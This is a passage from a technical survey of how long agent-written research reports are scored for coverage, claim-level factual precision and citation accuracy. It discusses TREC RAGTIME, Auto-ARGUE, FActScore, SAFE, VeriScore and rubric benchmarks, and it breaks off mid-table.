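The judge model's leniency explains only part of the gap in coverage. The organisers define coverage to include only facts from sentences with sound citations. The human scores follow that rule, but the automatic scores apparently don't. A run called v1_qwen got an automatic coverage score of 0.223, although only 0.4% of its sentences, or roughly one sentence across all 34 reports, passed the automatic citation check. The assessors gave it a coverage score of 0.005.

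If the facts in extractive_rag's reports had sound citations as often as its sentences did, applying the rule would lower its automatic coverage to 0.498 × 0.550, or about 0.27. That is much closer to the assessors' 0.227. The assessors' coverage ranking also agreed better with Auto-ARGUE's F1, which takes citations into account, than with its coverage score (0.704 against 0.549). Anyone using the software should check whether its coverage score includes facts with bad citations.

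The published F1 scores exaggerate the gap further. For extractive_rag, F1 is 0.562 using Auto-ARGUE's scores and 0.145 using the assessors'. But the harmonic mean of the human coverage and support scores is 0.32, more than twice the published figure, and the other runs show the same pattern. Computing F1 for each request before averaging lowers it somewhat, but only by 7% for this run's automatic score. A missing factor of 2 in the formula would explain the rest. That error would halve the human F1 scores without changing the rankings.

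### Longer reports

Only Auto-ARGUE marked the 10,000-character reports, because marking them by hand would have cost too much. Systems covered more of the key when they had more space, with the highest automatic coverage rising from 0.500 for short reports to 0.644 for long ones.

The order of the runs also changed. Tau between the short and long rankings was 0.849 for citation support but 0.583 for coverage. Some systems may be better at long reports, but the organisers point out that Auto-ARGUE disagreed with the assessors by about as much on the short reports, so the change may be noise in the automatic marking.

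The run with the highest coverage on long reports, genaius-question, shows the risk of relying on these scores. Its short reports scored 0.478 with Auto-ARGUE but 0.124 with the assessors, about half the best human score. The assessors did not score its long reports. This track's direct comparison between Auto-ARGUE and the assessors covers reports of about 330 words, while a commercial agent's report can run to 5,000.

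### Generating the questions automatically

*DoGMaTiQ* describes a program that writes the key as well, so that an evaluator can run Auto-ARGUE on a new request without any human-written questions. It starts with documents that a search system has found and works in three stages:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, summarises each document in its original language. It then writes one to six questions with answers in English.
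2. The program merges questions that mean the same thing. If one document gives the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another as 93 metres, the result is a single question with two acceptable answers. A model also removes implausible answers and decides whether a report must give all the answers or just one.
3. A classifier scores each question on 19 criteria, such as clarity and fit with the requester's background, and the program keeps the best 20. The classifier learned from human-written questions how to weight the criteria.

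The third stage made a large difference. *DoGMaTiQ* used Auto-ARGUE to score the RAGTIME reports with different keys and compared each resulting ranking with the ranking from the human-written key. Tau was 0.734 with the questions the classifier chose, 0.591 with 20 questions chosen at random, and 0.541 with the questions that came up most often in the documents.

That last result is a reason not to weight facts by how many documents contain them, the way the pyramid method weights them by how many summary writers include them. News articles repeat facts for reasons other than importance, and a fact that appears in few articles may still be essential, as veloprine's liver injuries would be.

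Agreement with hand-marked reports was lower. When Auto-ARGUE marked the reports, tau was 0.505 with the generated key and 0.578 with the human-written one. Replacing the human-written key therefore lowered tau by 0.07, much less than automatic marking had already lowered it. Part of the drop from automatic marking may come from the different treatment of badly cited facts. On the 2024 reports, the corresponding taus were 0.586 and 0.630.

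Agreement with the ranking from the human-written key also depended on which model wrote the questions. Tau was 0.734 when Claude wrote them and 0.319 when Llama did. Ten of the runs came from a system that used Llama to write its own questions before writing a report, and the Llama-written key inflated their scores.

Different sets of questions can produce similar rankings. For a request about the Murchison meteorite, the *DoGMaTiQ* team paired each of ten human-written questions with the closest generated one and judged only two pairs to be clear matches. For example, the assessor asked what the discovery of sugars in the meteorite indicates about the origin of life on Earth. The closest generated question was what method scientists had used to find the sugars. A report could answer the second question without explaining why the discovery matters.

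Coverage scores from the generated and human-written keys varied widely on single requests, so a person checking one report should edit the generated questions before using them.

### RAGTIME in 2026

The 2026 track tests this skill directly in a new task. Each system reads a request, searches the collection and submits a list of one-sentence questions that a report should answer. Assessors match these questions to the nuggets used for marking reports, and the system's score depends on how many nuggets are matched. This should show how often automatic lists miss what people consider important, which a comparison of rankings can't show. The organisers had not published results by early December 2026.

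A related project, TREC Auto-Judge, is collecting automatic judges from outside teams and testing them on two of the 2026 tracks. Submissions were due in mid-October, and the human assessments for comparison were due only after the TREC conference.

Other evaluations have begun to use Auto-ARGUE in place of assessors. In ACL's *Shared Task*, a competition for a 2026 workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the organisers chose it to judge reports based on news in the same four languages. They planned to run it with several models and measure how far the models agreed. Agreement would show that the scores don't depend on which model is used, but all the models could still score more generously than a person would.

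## Splitting the report into claims and verifying each one

In RAGTIME's short reports, 61% of sentences matched nothing in the answer key, and a false statement in one of those unmatched sentences would not have lowered the report's coverage. Measuring factual precision means checking them too. A splitter, usually a language model, divides the whole report into atomic claims, and a judge model compares each claim with evidence.

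### One sentence through every step

Suppose a report describes the main trial of veloprine and continues:

> Over the next two years it cut hospital admissions by 30% in patients who also took a diuretic, and the manufacturer has begun a larger trial, which is encouraging.

In this invented case, a follow-up paper found 30% fewer admissions among participants who took a diuretic, but little difference across all participants. The trial registry lists the larger trial as planned, and it hasn't started. The sentence therefore makes one true claim and one false one. A careful checker would handle it like this:

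1. **Select what can be checked.** The checker drops "which is encouraging", because it is an opinion, and keeps the rest.
2. **Split.** Two facts remain, one about admissions and one about the new trial. The diuretic stays with the 30%, because the figure is true only of the patients who took one.
3. **Decontextualise.** "It" becomes "veloprine", "the manufacturer" becomes "veloprine's manufacturer", and "the next two years" becomes "the two years after the main trial".
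4. **Remove duplicates.** If the report's summary repeats the 30% figure, the list keeps only one copy, so that one fact doesn't count twice.
5. **Retrieve evidence.** The checker uses each claim as a search query. To test citation support, it would open the cited page instead.
6. **Judge.** Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, require the evidence to support every part of a claim and contradict none of it. The claim about admissions passes and the one about the new trial fails.
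7. **Aggregate.** One claim of two passes, so factual precision is 50%.

A careless splitter could produce a very different list from the same sentence:

| Split | Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | In the two years after the main trial, veloprine cut hospital admissions by 30% in patients who also took a diuretic | Supported | The follow-up paper gives this result |
| Good | Veloprine's manufacturer has begun a larger trial of the drug | Unsupported | The registry lists it as planned |
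| Bad | Veloprine cut hospital admissions by 30% | Unsupported | Without the condition, the claim is false |
| Bad | Some patients took a diuretic | Supported | True, but trivial |
| Bad | A diuretic is a medicine | Supported | True, but not something the report was telling anyone |
| Bad | The manufacturer has begun a larger trial | Supported | The search found another company's trial |

The bad split gives a precision of 75%, higher than the good split's, even though it leads to the wrong verdict on both of the sentence's claims.

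Conditions like the one about the diuretic often cause trouble. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025), two people independently split three German administrative documents into facts, and seven language models split 800. The guidelines covered conditions and conjunctions and went through several revisions, but agreement still varied widely between people, between models, and between people and models. The annotators differed most on how finely to divide conjunctions and conditions and on whether to repeat a condition in each fact. The models often left conditions out.

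One safeguard is to make the splitter identify such links before it writes any claims. The splitter in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) first rewrites the sentence so that it makes sense on its own, then lists the relationships that the claims must preserve, such as causes, comparisons and negations, before splitting it.

Selecting which sentences to check also causes errors. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested each step separately on answers to questions about video and audio. People had labelled 580 sentences as checkable or not. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 84.2% (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of sentence), where guessing would give 50%. If the model wrongly sets a sentence aside, that sentence never reaches the judge.

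### FActScore

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies, which consist mostly of specific facts that Wikipedia is likely to contain. They asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into facts. Human annotators then corrected the results, dividing facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Other annotators looked for each fact in Wikipedia and marked it as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. The typical biography had 26 to 41 facts, depending on the system, and cost $4 to check. When two people checked the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels.

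Min and colleagues found that 42.5% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies were supported, compared with 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which used a search engine. The share of supported facts was much lower for little-known people, falling from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT, and facts later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones. PerplexityAI gave citations for about 36% of its supported sentences and about 38% of its unsupported ones, so a citation did not indicate that a sentence was accurate.

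The score rests on three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies meet these assumptions fairly well, but research reports often don't. For example, a fact about Veloprine's liver injuries would count no more than the month of its approval. Wikipedia also has gaps. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's facts about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found support for three. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same definition and assumptions.

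### SAFE and its target number of facts

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, which checks claims with Google Search and so can be used on subjects other than biography. Using search made decontextualisation necessary, because a claim such as "His notable film credits include The Game" is clear to a checker reading that actor's Wikipedia page but useless as a search query. SAFE splits the text with a prompt almost identical to FActScore's, then has a model rewrite each claim to replace vague references. Another call to the model decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check.

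Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts on about 16,000 facts with those of Min and colleagues' annotators and found that they agreed on 72%. In a sample of 100 disagreements, Wei and colleagues judged SAFE to be right in 76. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators. Some of the disagreements may have arisen because the annotators used only Wikipedia while SAFE searched the web. Song and colleagues point out that the comparison covered only biographies, so it is weak evidence of how well SAFE works on other subjects.

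The relevance check can discard claims that matter. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, it removed 11% of the 211 claims, and more than half of those removed were relevant. One gave the construction date of an Italian castle, in an answer to a question about beautifully decorated castles.

SAFE also added the recall term in F1@K to stop systems from scoring well by writing very little. This term measures recall against a target of K supported claims. The score depends heavily on K. If an answer makes 20 claims and 16 are supported, its precision is 0.8. When K is 11, its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.89, but these fall to 0.5 and 0.62 when K is 32.

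Both of those targets come from Song and colleagues, who set K separately for each kind of question, using the median number of claims in all the models' answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead. Either way, the target depends on how much other systems wrote. If wordier systems are added, K can rise, which lowers the score of an unchanged answer. In Song and colleagues' results, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and an earlier version averaged 56.0. They attribute the gap to length, since the later version wrote about nine sentences per answer and the earlier one about sixteen.

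The target number of facts, K, also doesn't depend on which facts a reader needs. If K is 20, a report with 20 accurate statements about veloprine's chemistry has a recall of 1 even if it omits the liver injuries, while a report with only the ten facts that matter to a patient has a recall of 0.5.

### VeriScore

FActScore and SAFE are designed to turn everything in a text into claims, including jokes, advice and hypothetical examples. SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" from one text and "3.2 is a number" from another. VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims, each of which describes a single event or state with all the details needed to identify it. Its splitter receives each sentence along with the question, up to three sentences before it and one after it, so it can replace pronouns while extracting claims.

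Three annotators compared VeriScore's lists with SAFE's for 120 texts, ranging from Wikipedia articles to fiction. They preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments (93%). The test suited VeriScore because the annotators judged which list had the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was built to produce. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

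The annotators then judged 320 claims using search results. All three judged the same 50 claims and agreed on 82% of them. Overall, they found 55% of the claims supported and 3% contradicted. The other 42% were inconclusive, usually because the search results didn't mention part of the claim. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so an unsupported claim is far more likely to lack evidence than to be contradicted.

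Song and colleagues read the full web pages behind the search results for 15 of the inconclusive claims, which confirmed one. Two others were too vague to check. Further searches on the remaining 12 found weak evidence against one and nothing decisive on the rest.

VeriScore's claims from answers to general questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims from biographies, and splitting VeriScore's claims further often loses the point. One example is the claim that a karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm that he won and that he had the reputation without confirming that the win strengthened it. Research reports probably contain many claims of this kind, because their conclusions are often about causes, trends and comparisons, where the link between the facts needs checking.

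Later work has made the method faster and adapted it to particular fields. *VeriFastScore* (2025) set out to speed up VeriScore, which took about four hours to extract claims from 400 answers on one GPU. *MedScore* (2025) adapts the splitter to medical answers and reports that the choice of verification method also greatly affects the score. *Only Say What You Know* still used VeriScore as its main measure in May 2026, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

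### How much the choice of splitter matters

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measured how the splitter affects the results. The researchers took the biographies that 12 models had written for FActScore, split them in seven ways, and used the same judge each time. Across the seven methods, the number of claims per biography averaged from 20.2 to 43.5, and average factual precision ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%.

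Most of that range in precision comes from one method, which used a grammatical parser. It produced claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights, and only 86% of its claims followed from the original sentence. The other six methods all scored between 33.0% and 35.3%, even though the finest split produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest. The finest and coarsest methods also ranked the 12 models almost identically, with 64 of the 66 pairs in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.94). The choice among reasonable splitters therefore has little effect on how systems rank, but more on their absolute scores. GPT-4, for example, scored 51.1% with the finest split and 56.1% with another.

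Wanner and colleagues recommend comparing each claim with the sentence it came from and deleting any that the sentence doesn't support, so that errors the splitter introduced don't count against the report. This filter raised average scores by 2.5 to 4.2 points, although some of the gain may come from refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", which the splitters had also turned into claims. The filter cannot recover claims that the splitter failed to extract.

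### How much context a claim needs

Splitting a report into smaller claims makes errors easier to locate, but leaves each claim with less of its original context. *Molecular Facts* proposes giving each claim enough context to stand alone and no more. If "John Smith" could refer to several people, a checker might need "the economist John Smith". Adding his employer, birthplace and latest book would add three more details that could be wrong, and if the claim failed, the checker wouldn't know which part was wrong.

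Adding context also requires interpreting the sentence correctly. For example, "Doctors stopped giving veloprine to patients with liver damage" could mean that doctors took patients off the drug who already had liver damage, or that the drug damaged some patients' livers and their doctors then withdrew it. If the splitter picks one reading without evidence for it, it may send the judge a claim that the report didn't make.

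Claimify, the method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), flags sentences that have several plausible readings when the context doesn't show which is right. In the paper's tests, 99% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the source text, which tied with one other method for the highest rate. Claimify was also the least likely to omit context that would have changed the verdict on a claim. Someone checking a report can follow up on a flagged sentence by asking the agent which reading it meant or by looking at the source.

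### When splitting causes more errors than it prevents

Splitting should make each judgment easier. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how, when a judge assesses a three-part claim all at once, strong evidence for two parts can outweigh a contradiction of the third. But every additional claim needs its own search and verdict, and either can go wrong.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested which effect is larger. Each text in their datasets had a human label for whether it was supported as a whole. They had judge models assess the texts unsplit, then again after each of three splitters had divided them. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to decide whether a passage supports a claim, and WiCE is a dataset of claims from Wikipedia whose creators also wrote a splitting prompt. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent:

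| Texts and judge | Not split | VeriScore's splitter | WiCE's splitter | FActScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On the short Wikipedia claims, two of the splitters helped the weaker judge slightly, but all three hurt the stronger one. On the longer ChatGPT answers, moderate splitting sometimes helped. FActScore's splitter, which produced the most claims, lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by more than seven points.

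Hu and colleagues read cases that the judge got right before splitting and wrong afterwards. They found four kinds of splitting error: leaving out context, creating ambiguity, dividing the text too finely, and changing its meaning. FActScore's splitter tended to divide too finely, while VeriScore's tended to omit context. When GPT-4o flagged such errors and the splitter revised its list, accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's splitter, but only from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's. Most of the benefit came from repairing bad splits, and the best result was only three points higher than accuracy without splitting.

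Other studies have also had mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims into their two to four component facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance and cost two to four times as much. For claims about numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) reports a 31.6% improvement from splitting, while *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that it made verification worse, mainly because some of the sub-questions led the model away from the point of the claim.

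*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) suggests that the benefit of splitting a claim depends largely on the evidence. F1 rose by 0.06 when each smaller claim came with evidence chosen for it, but barely changed when every smaller claim got the same evidence as the original. On another dataset, adding noisy smaller claims without labels or evidence of their own lowered F1 by 0.07. A checker that splits a sentence should therefore search again for each part instead of reusing the evidence it found for the whole sentence.

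These experiments mostly measure whether a judge reaches the right verdict on an entire text. Someone auditing a report also needs to know where the errors are, which a single verdict on 5,000 words would not show. The evidence is a reason to stop splitting once a claim is small enough to compare with a source in one step, as many short sentences already are.

### Training the splitter to suit the judge

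If the best claim size depends on the judge, a splitter could learn that size from the judge's results. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trained a model to decide when to split, but left the splitter itself unchanged. Magomere and colleagues trained the splitter, first on examples from a much larger model and then through reinforcement learning. In the second stage, it tried several splits of the same text and became more likely to produce the kind that scored well. A split earned points for correct formatting, for leading the judge to the right verdict, and for meeting a checklist of qualities such as including every necessary qualifier.

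They tested it in six settings with MiniCheck as the judge. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts, in per cent:

| Splitter | Average claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| The 2025 method | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Magomere and colleagues' prompt, before training | 7.8 | 69.2 |
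| The same prompt, after training | 8.1 | 71.8 |

Both extremes did worse than the splitters that made about eight claims per text. The 2025 method's problem is clearest on BingChat, a set of long answers from Microsoft's chatbot. With so little splitting, the judge recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a search for a large, mostly true claim is unlikely to find the evidence against its one false part.

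The gains from training were modest and uneven. A model about 50 times larger scored 71.1 with the same prompt and no training. On FELM, the set of ChatGPT answers that Hu and colleagues had used, the trained splitter scored 67.2, slightly below the untrained one's 68.6.

When training rewarded only formatting and the judge's accuracy, the splitter learned to make fewer, larger claims. This raised its score on biographies like those it had trained on, but lowered its score on FELM to 64.9. The checklist and the examples from the larger model prevented most of that loss.

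The trained splitter also did better than an untrained one in five of the six settings when paired with a judge it had not trained with. The exception was the BingChat answers, where its macro-F1 was 18.7, compared with 24.9 for the untrained splitter. These answers were the longest texts in the test, averaging about 30 claims each, so they are the closest to a research report.

### How splitting and judging errors combine

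Errors in splitting a report and errors in judging its claims can add up or cancel out. Suppose a report makes 200 claims, of which 160 are true, so its factual precision is 80%. The splitter makes 10 true claims false by dropping a condition, makes 10 false claims true by dropping the false detail, and adds 40 trivial facts. This leaves 200 true claims and 40 false ones. If the judge passes 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, it passes 188 of 240. The measured precision is about 78%, close to the correct 80% because the errors mostly cancel out.

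| Item on the list | Number | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, split correctly | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| True claim made false by the split | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| False claim, split correctly | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| False claim made true by the split | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Trivial fact added by the split | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Total | 240 | 188 | 52 |

The final score is 188/240, or 78%, which is close to the correct figure of 80%. But the checker flagged only 25 of the report's 40 false claims, and 27 of its 52 flags are false alarms. Even a perfect judge, given the same list, would produce a score of 83% and miss the 10 false claims that the splitter had made true. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) likewise points out that if a single claim is split wrongly, correct verdicts on all the pieces can still produce the wrong verdict on the whole.

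Errors cancelled out similarly in Min and colleagues' automated version of FActScore. On ChatGPT's biographies, where the human score was 58.3%, a small LLaMA model combined with a test of word probabilities gave 58.7%, while ChatGPT as the judge gave 65.1%. Yet ChatGPT was better at identifying individual unsupported facts, with an F1 of 80.2% compared with 70.5%. Most of its mistakes were marking unsupported facts as supported, which raised the score, while the smaller model's mistakes went in both directions.

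Min and colleagues report an error of less than 2% for the automated score, but that requires choosing the best judge for each system. The LLaMA combination that closely matched the human score for ChatGPT missed PerplexityAI's by 9.9 points. Someone evaluating a new system would not know in advance which judge to choose.

The rule for combining verdicts on claims matters when a whole sentence or answer gets a single verdict. Under a strict rule, the text passes only if every claim passes. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, independently of one another, an entirely true sentence has a 66% chance of passing when split into four claims, and a 43% chance when split into eight. *CREDENCE* uses a strict rule with three outcomes. It labels the whole text contradicted if any claim is contradicted, and uncertain if no claim is contradicted but at least one is uncertain.

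Hu and colleagues used the harmonic mean of the judge's scores to reduce the effect of a single mistake, and counted a text as supported if the mean was above 0.5. A false claim lowers the mean less in a long text than in a short one. If the judge gives three claims 0.95 and a clearly false one 0.05, the mean is 0.17, and the text fails. With 29 claims at 0.95 and one at 0.05, the mean is 0.59, and the text passes.

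### Claim-level figures from a laboratory

AI companies use similar methods to report how often their models make factual errors. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had a language model with web access extract the factual claims from answers to typical ChatGPT prompts and check them for major and minor errors. The share of claims with an error was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning model than for its predecessor, o3, and the share of answers with at least one major error was 78% lower.

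The second measure is closer to what a reader experiences, because a low error rate per claim can still leave many answers with an error. If 2% of claims contain a major error and the errors are independent, about 45% of 30-claim answers will contain at least one major error.

OpenAI also had people judge the claims its grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader's verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more of the real errors than the people did. This tests the judge but not the splitter, because the people saw only those claims. Two companies' error rates are therefore comparable only if both used the same prompts, splitter and judge.

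## What fact-level checks have found in agent-written reports

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 cover ordinary chatbot answers. Since 2025, other groups have applied fact lists and claim checks to deep research agents, whose reports are longer and cite many more sources. Most of these studies replace or supplement nuggets with a rubric, a list of criteria for judging a report. A criterion can require a particular fact, but it can also cover the reasoning, the presentation or a fault to avoid.

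### From nuggets to rubrics

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 101 research tasks with 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 per task. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, another reviewed them until the two agreed, and a third made final changes. These contributors had strong backgrounds in science and technology and chose topics they knew, but they were not specialists in each subject. No language model wrote any of the criteria, and the project took more than 2,800 hours.

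One task asks whether social media has done society more good than harm. Three of its criteria are:

- The report covers at least five areas of society, such as politics and mental health (+5).
- It mentions a law or policy response in at least one area (+3).
- It makes blanket statements about mental health without citations (−4).

The criterion about laws is close to a nugget, although any of several laws will satisfy it. The criterion about areas of society tests the report's scope. The criterion with the negative weight has no equivalent in an answer key, where a careless sentence matches no nugget and so does not lower the report's score.

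Each criterion gets a mark of 1 if satisfied, 0.5 if partially satisfied and 0 if not satisfied. The score is the sum of each weight times its mark, divided by the sum of the positive weights. A report that covers five areas, mentions no laws and partially satisfies the negative criterion on blanket statements scores (5 + 0 − 2)/8, or 0.375. Sharma and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no version that treats "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The same report then scores 5/8, or 0.625, because the partial fault no longer counts.

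*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, has much heavier penalties. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, worked with a language model to write 3,934 criteria for 100 tasks, and 415 of the criteria describe faults. A correct fact earns at most 20 points, while a dangerous medical recommendation can subtract 500, which can cancel all the points the report earned elsewhere.

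### How well judge models apply the criteria

Sharma and colleagues had nine people mark reports and compared their marks with those of three judge models. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no marks but 0.53 to 0.57 with partial credit. Part of the drop comes from adding a third mark, since random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common marks and 0.33 with three.

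The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding a few examples in brackets, like the ones in the criterion about areas of society, raised yes-or-no agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by about 0.2, to between 0.51 and 0.56.

In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) first asked judge models for an overall rating of each quality they were measuring. The ratings agreed with people's judgments less than 60% of the time on a scale of 0 to 10 and, according to the team's conference slides, less than 50% of the time on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge models tended to form a favourable impression early and then justify it in general terms, without going through the report sentence by sentence.

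They replaced the ratings with narrower tasks:

- For coverage and presentation, the judge answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions.
- For contradictions and missing citations, it lists every specific problem, and the number of problems determines the score.
- For depth of analysis, it compares two reports side by side.
- For citation accuracy, it opens each cited page and checks whether the page exists, is relevant and supports the claims attached to it.

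Wang and colleagues report 100% agreement between people and the AI judges on coverage, but they counted a person's answer to each of 72 questions as a match if it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or both. When the two judges give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is bound to match. On the presentation checklist, at least one judge matched people 98.3% of the time, while Gemini alone matched them 95% of the time and GPT-5 alone 85%. People confirmed 82% of the contradictions and 86% of the missing citations that the judges listed, but these percentages don't measure how many problems the judges missed.

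*DEER*, a benchmark from LG AI Research, helps explain what a judge needs. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, scored every report on the same 101 rubric items, which cover qualities such as scope, reasoning and structure. For each of the 50 tasks, a specialist also wrote a list of the content that a good report should include, and another specialist reviewed it. Han and colleagues then compared five judge models with specialists who had rated 45 reports, adding one kind of instruction at a time:

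| What the judge models had | Average correlation with specialists |
|---|---|
| Only a request for an overall judgment | 0.64 |
| A set of broad qualities as well | 0.67 |
| The detailed rubric items as well | 0.62 |
| The specialist's list of expected content as well | 0.75 |
| Two specialists compared with each other | 0.81 |

The improvement came from telling the judge what an expert would expect to find, which is much the same information as an answer key. Splitting general qualities into finer items did not help. The correlation of 0.64 for overall judgments doesn't contradict the failure of overall ratings in *LiveResearchBench*, because a judge that always gives two points more than a person does can correlate perfectly with that person without ever giving the same rating.

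### What the reports leave out

Coverage scores vary widely between studies, mostly because the lists come from different places. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 turn each of their 100 prompts into a checklist, which experts then corrected. One prompt asks for the size of the American market for business AI services in 2024 and 2025, and an item on its checklist asks whether the report gives the market size for those years. Reports did well on questions like this. The table shows coverage, along with a score for how few claims lacked a citation, for six of the 17 systems:

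| System | Coverage | Claims linked to citations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Heavy | 89.3 | 64.7 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 85.0 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 83.4 | 69.0 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 75.8 | 64.6 |
| Open Deep Research, using GPT-5 | 65.3 | 77.2 |
| Deerflow+, using GPT-5 | 61.6 | 81.4 |

The last two systems, which divide the work among several agents, covered less than GPT-5 did with a simple search tool. Wang and colleagues suggest that these systems lose information when they compress hundreds of web pages to fit the model's memory.

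A high score on such a checklist mainly shows that the agent did what the prompt asked. Sharma and colleagues also included points that a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as a treatment's side effects. In tasks with such criteria, missing these points accounted for 45% to 49% of an agent's failures on average, though that share depends partly on how many of these criteria the rubrics contain. Overall, Gemini's agent scored 67.7% with partial credit, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%.

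Han and colleagues found that the agents wrote well but were weaker at fulfilling the request. On a scale of 1 to 10, OpenAI's agent scored 7.7 for format and style but 4.7 for fulfilling the request. Giving a model web search did not raise the request score, which stayed at 5.6 for GPT-5 and fell from 5.0 to 4.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. This may be because specialists adapted the tasks from difficult exam questions that depend more on reasoning than on finding recent information.

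Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined the research process to find out why agents omit things. They reconstructed each agent's plans, searches and interim notes from what its web page displayed. Some omissions began with the plan. OpenAI's agent ignored 4% of the conditions in users' requests, such as that a job should be full-time, while Gemini's ignored 19% and Salesforce's 28%.

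Agents also left out information they had found. Zhan and colleagues grouped the retrieved passages by meaning and looked at the groups most relevant to the question. Agents ignored 84% of the small groups, compared with 74% of the large ones. A fact that appears on only a few pages, as veloprine's liver injuries might, is therefore less likely to reach the report. But some of this difference comes from the counting method, because a group counts as used if the agent draws on any passage in it, and a large group has more passages.

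### Unsupported claims and bad citations

OpenAI's o3 agent had the third-highest coverage of the 17 systems that Wang and colleagues tested, but the lowest score for linking claims to citations. It scored 30.9, which corresponds to about 13 uncited claims per report. The scoring counts problems without dividing by report length, so it penalizes agents that write very long reports.

Wang and colleagues checked whether citations were accurate for three systems on two kinds of task. The figures are average errors per report:

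| Task and system | Dead links | Irrelevant pages | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad search, GPT-5 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 13.3 |
| Broad search, Grok-4 Deep Research | 6.8 | 6.8 | 33.4 |
| Broad search, Open Deep Research | 5.0 | 5.2 | 19.7 |
| Market analysis, GPT-5 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 43.8 |
| Market analysis, Grok-4 Deep Research | 6.3 | 6.4 | 61.5 |
| Market analysis, Open Deep Research | 11.9 | 11.6 | 68.4 |

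Every system made more errors on market analysis than on broad search. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of citations alongside these totals, so the totals are not error rates. They also count each citation that fails to support its claim as an error, so a claim that cites five pages and is supported by only one adds four errors. Similarly, a sentence with several citations could fail in RAGTIME despite being correct. Wang and colleagues report that people agreed with 87.1% of the judge's decisions about citation accuracy.

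Accuracy percentages can also mislead because a report with a lower percentage may contain more good citations. Sharma and colleagues cite figures of 111 citations per report at 81% accuracy for Gemini's agent and 31 at 90% for Perplexity's. At those rates, a Gemini report has about 90 good citations and 21 bad ones, while a Perplexity report has about 28 good and three bad.

Many claims in a report have no citation of their own because an earlier sentence has already given the source. For example, a report might cite the trial registry when it introduces veloprine's trial, then mention the 412 participants again two pages later without a citation. Han and colleagues' checker looks for the earlier sentences that a claim depends on and tests the claim against the pages those sentences cite. Using GPT-5 mini, the checker extracted about 91% of the claims that people had listed, and its verification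 step had an F1 of up to 92%. It does not test claims that it cannot trace to any source, which may be the most worrying kind for a reader.

Zhan and colleagues separated two kinds of unsupported claim. A misattributed claim cites the wrong page, but another page the agent retrieved does support it. A fabricated claim has no support in anything the agent retrieved. The difference matters to someone correcting a report, because the first needs a new citation and the second needs new evidence. The rates include claims in the agents' interim notes:

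| Agent | Fabricated | Misattributed | Total |
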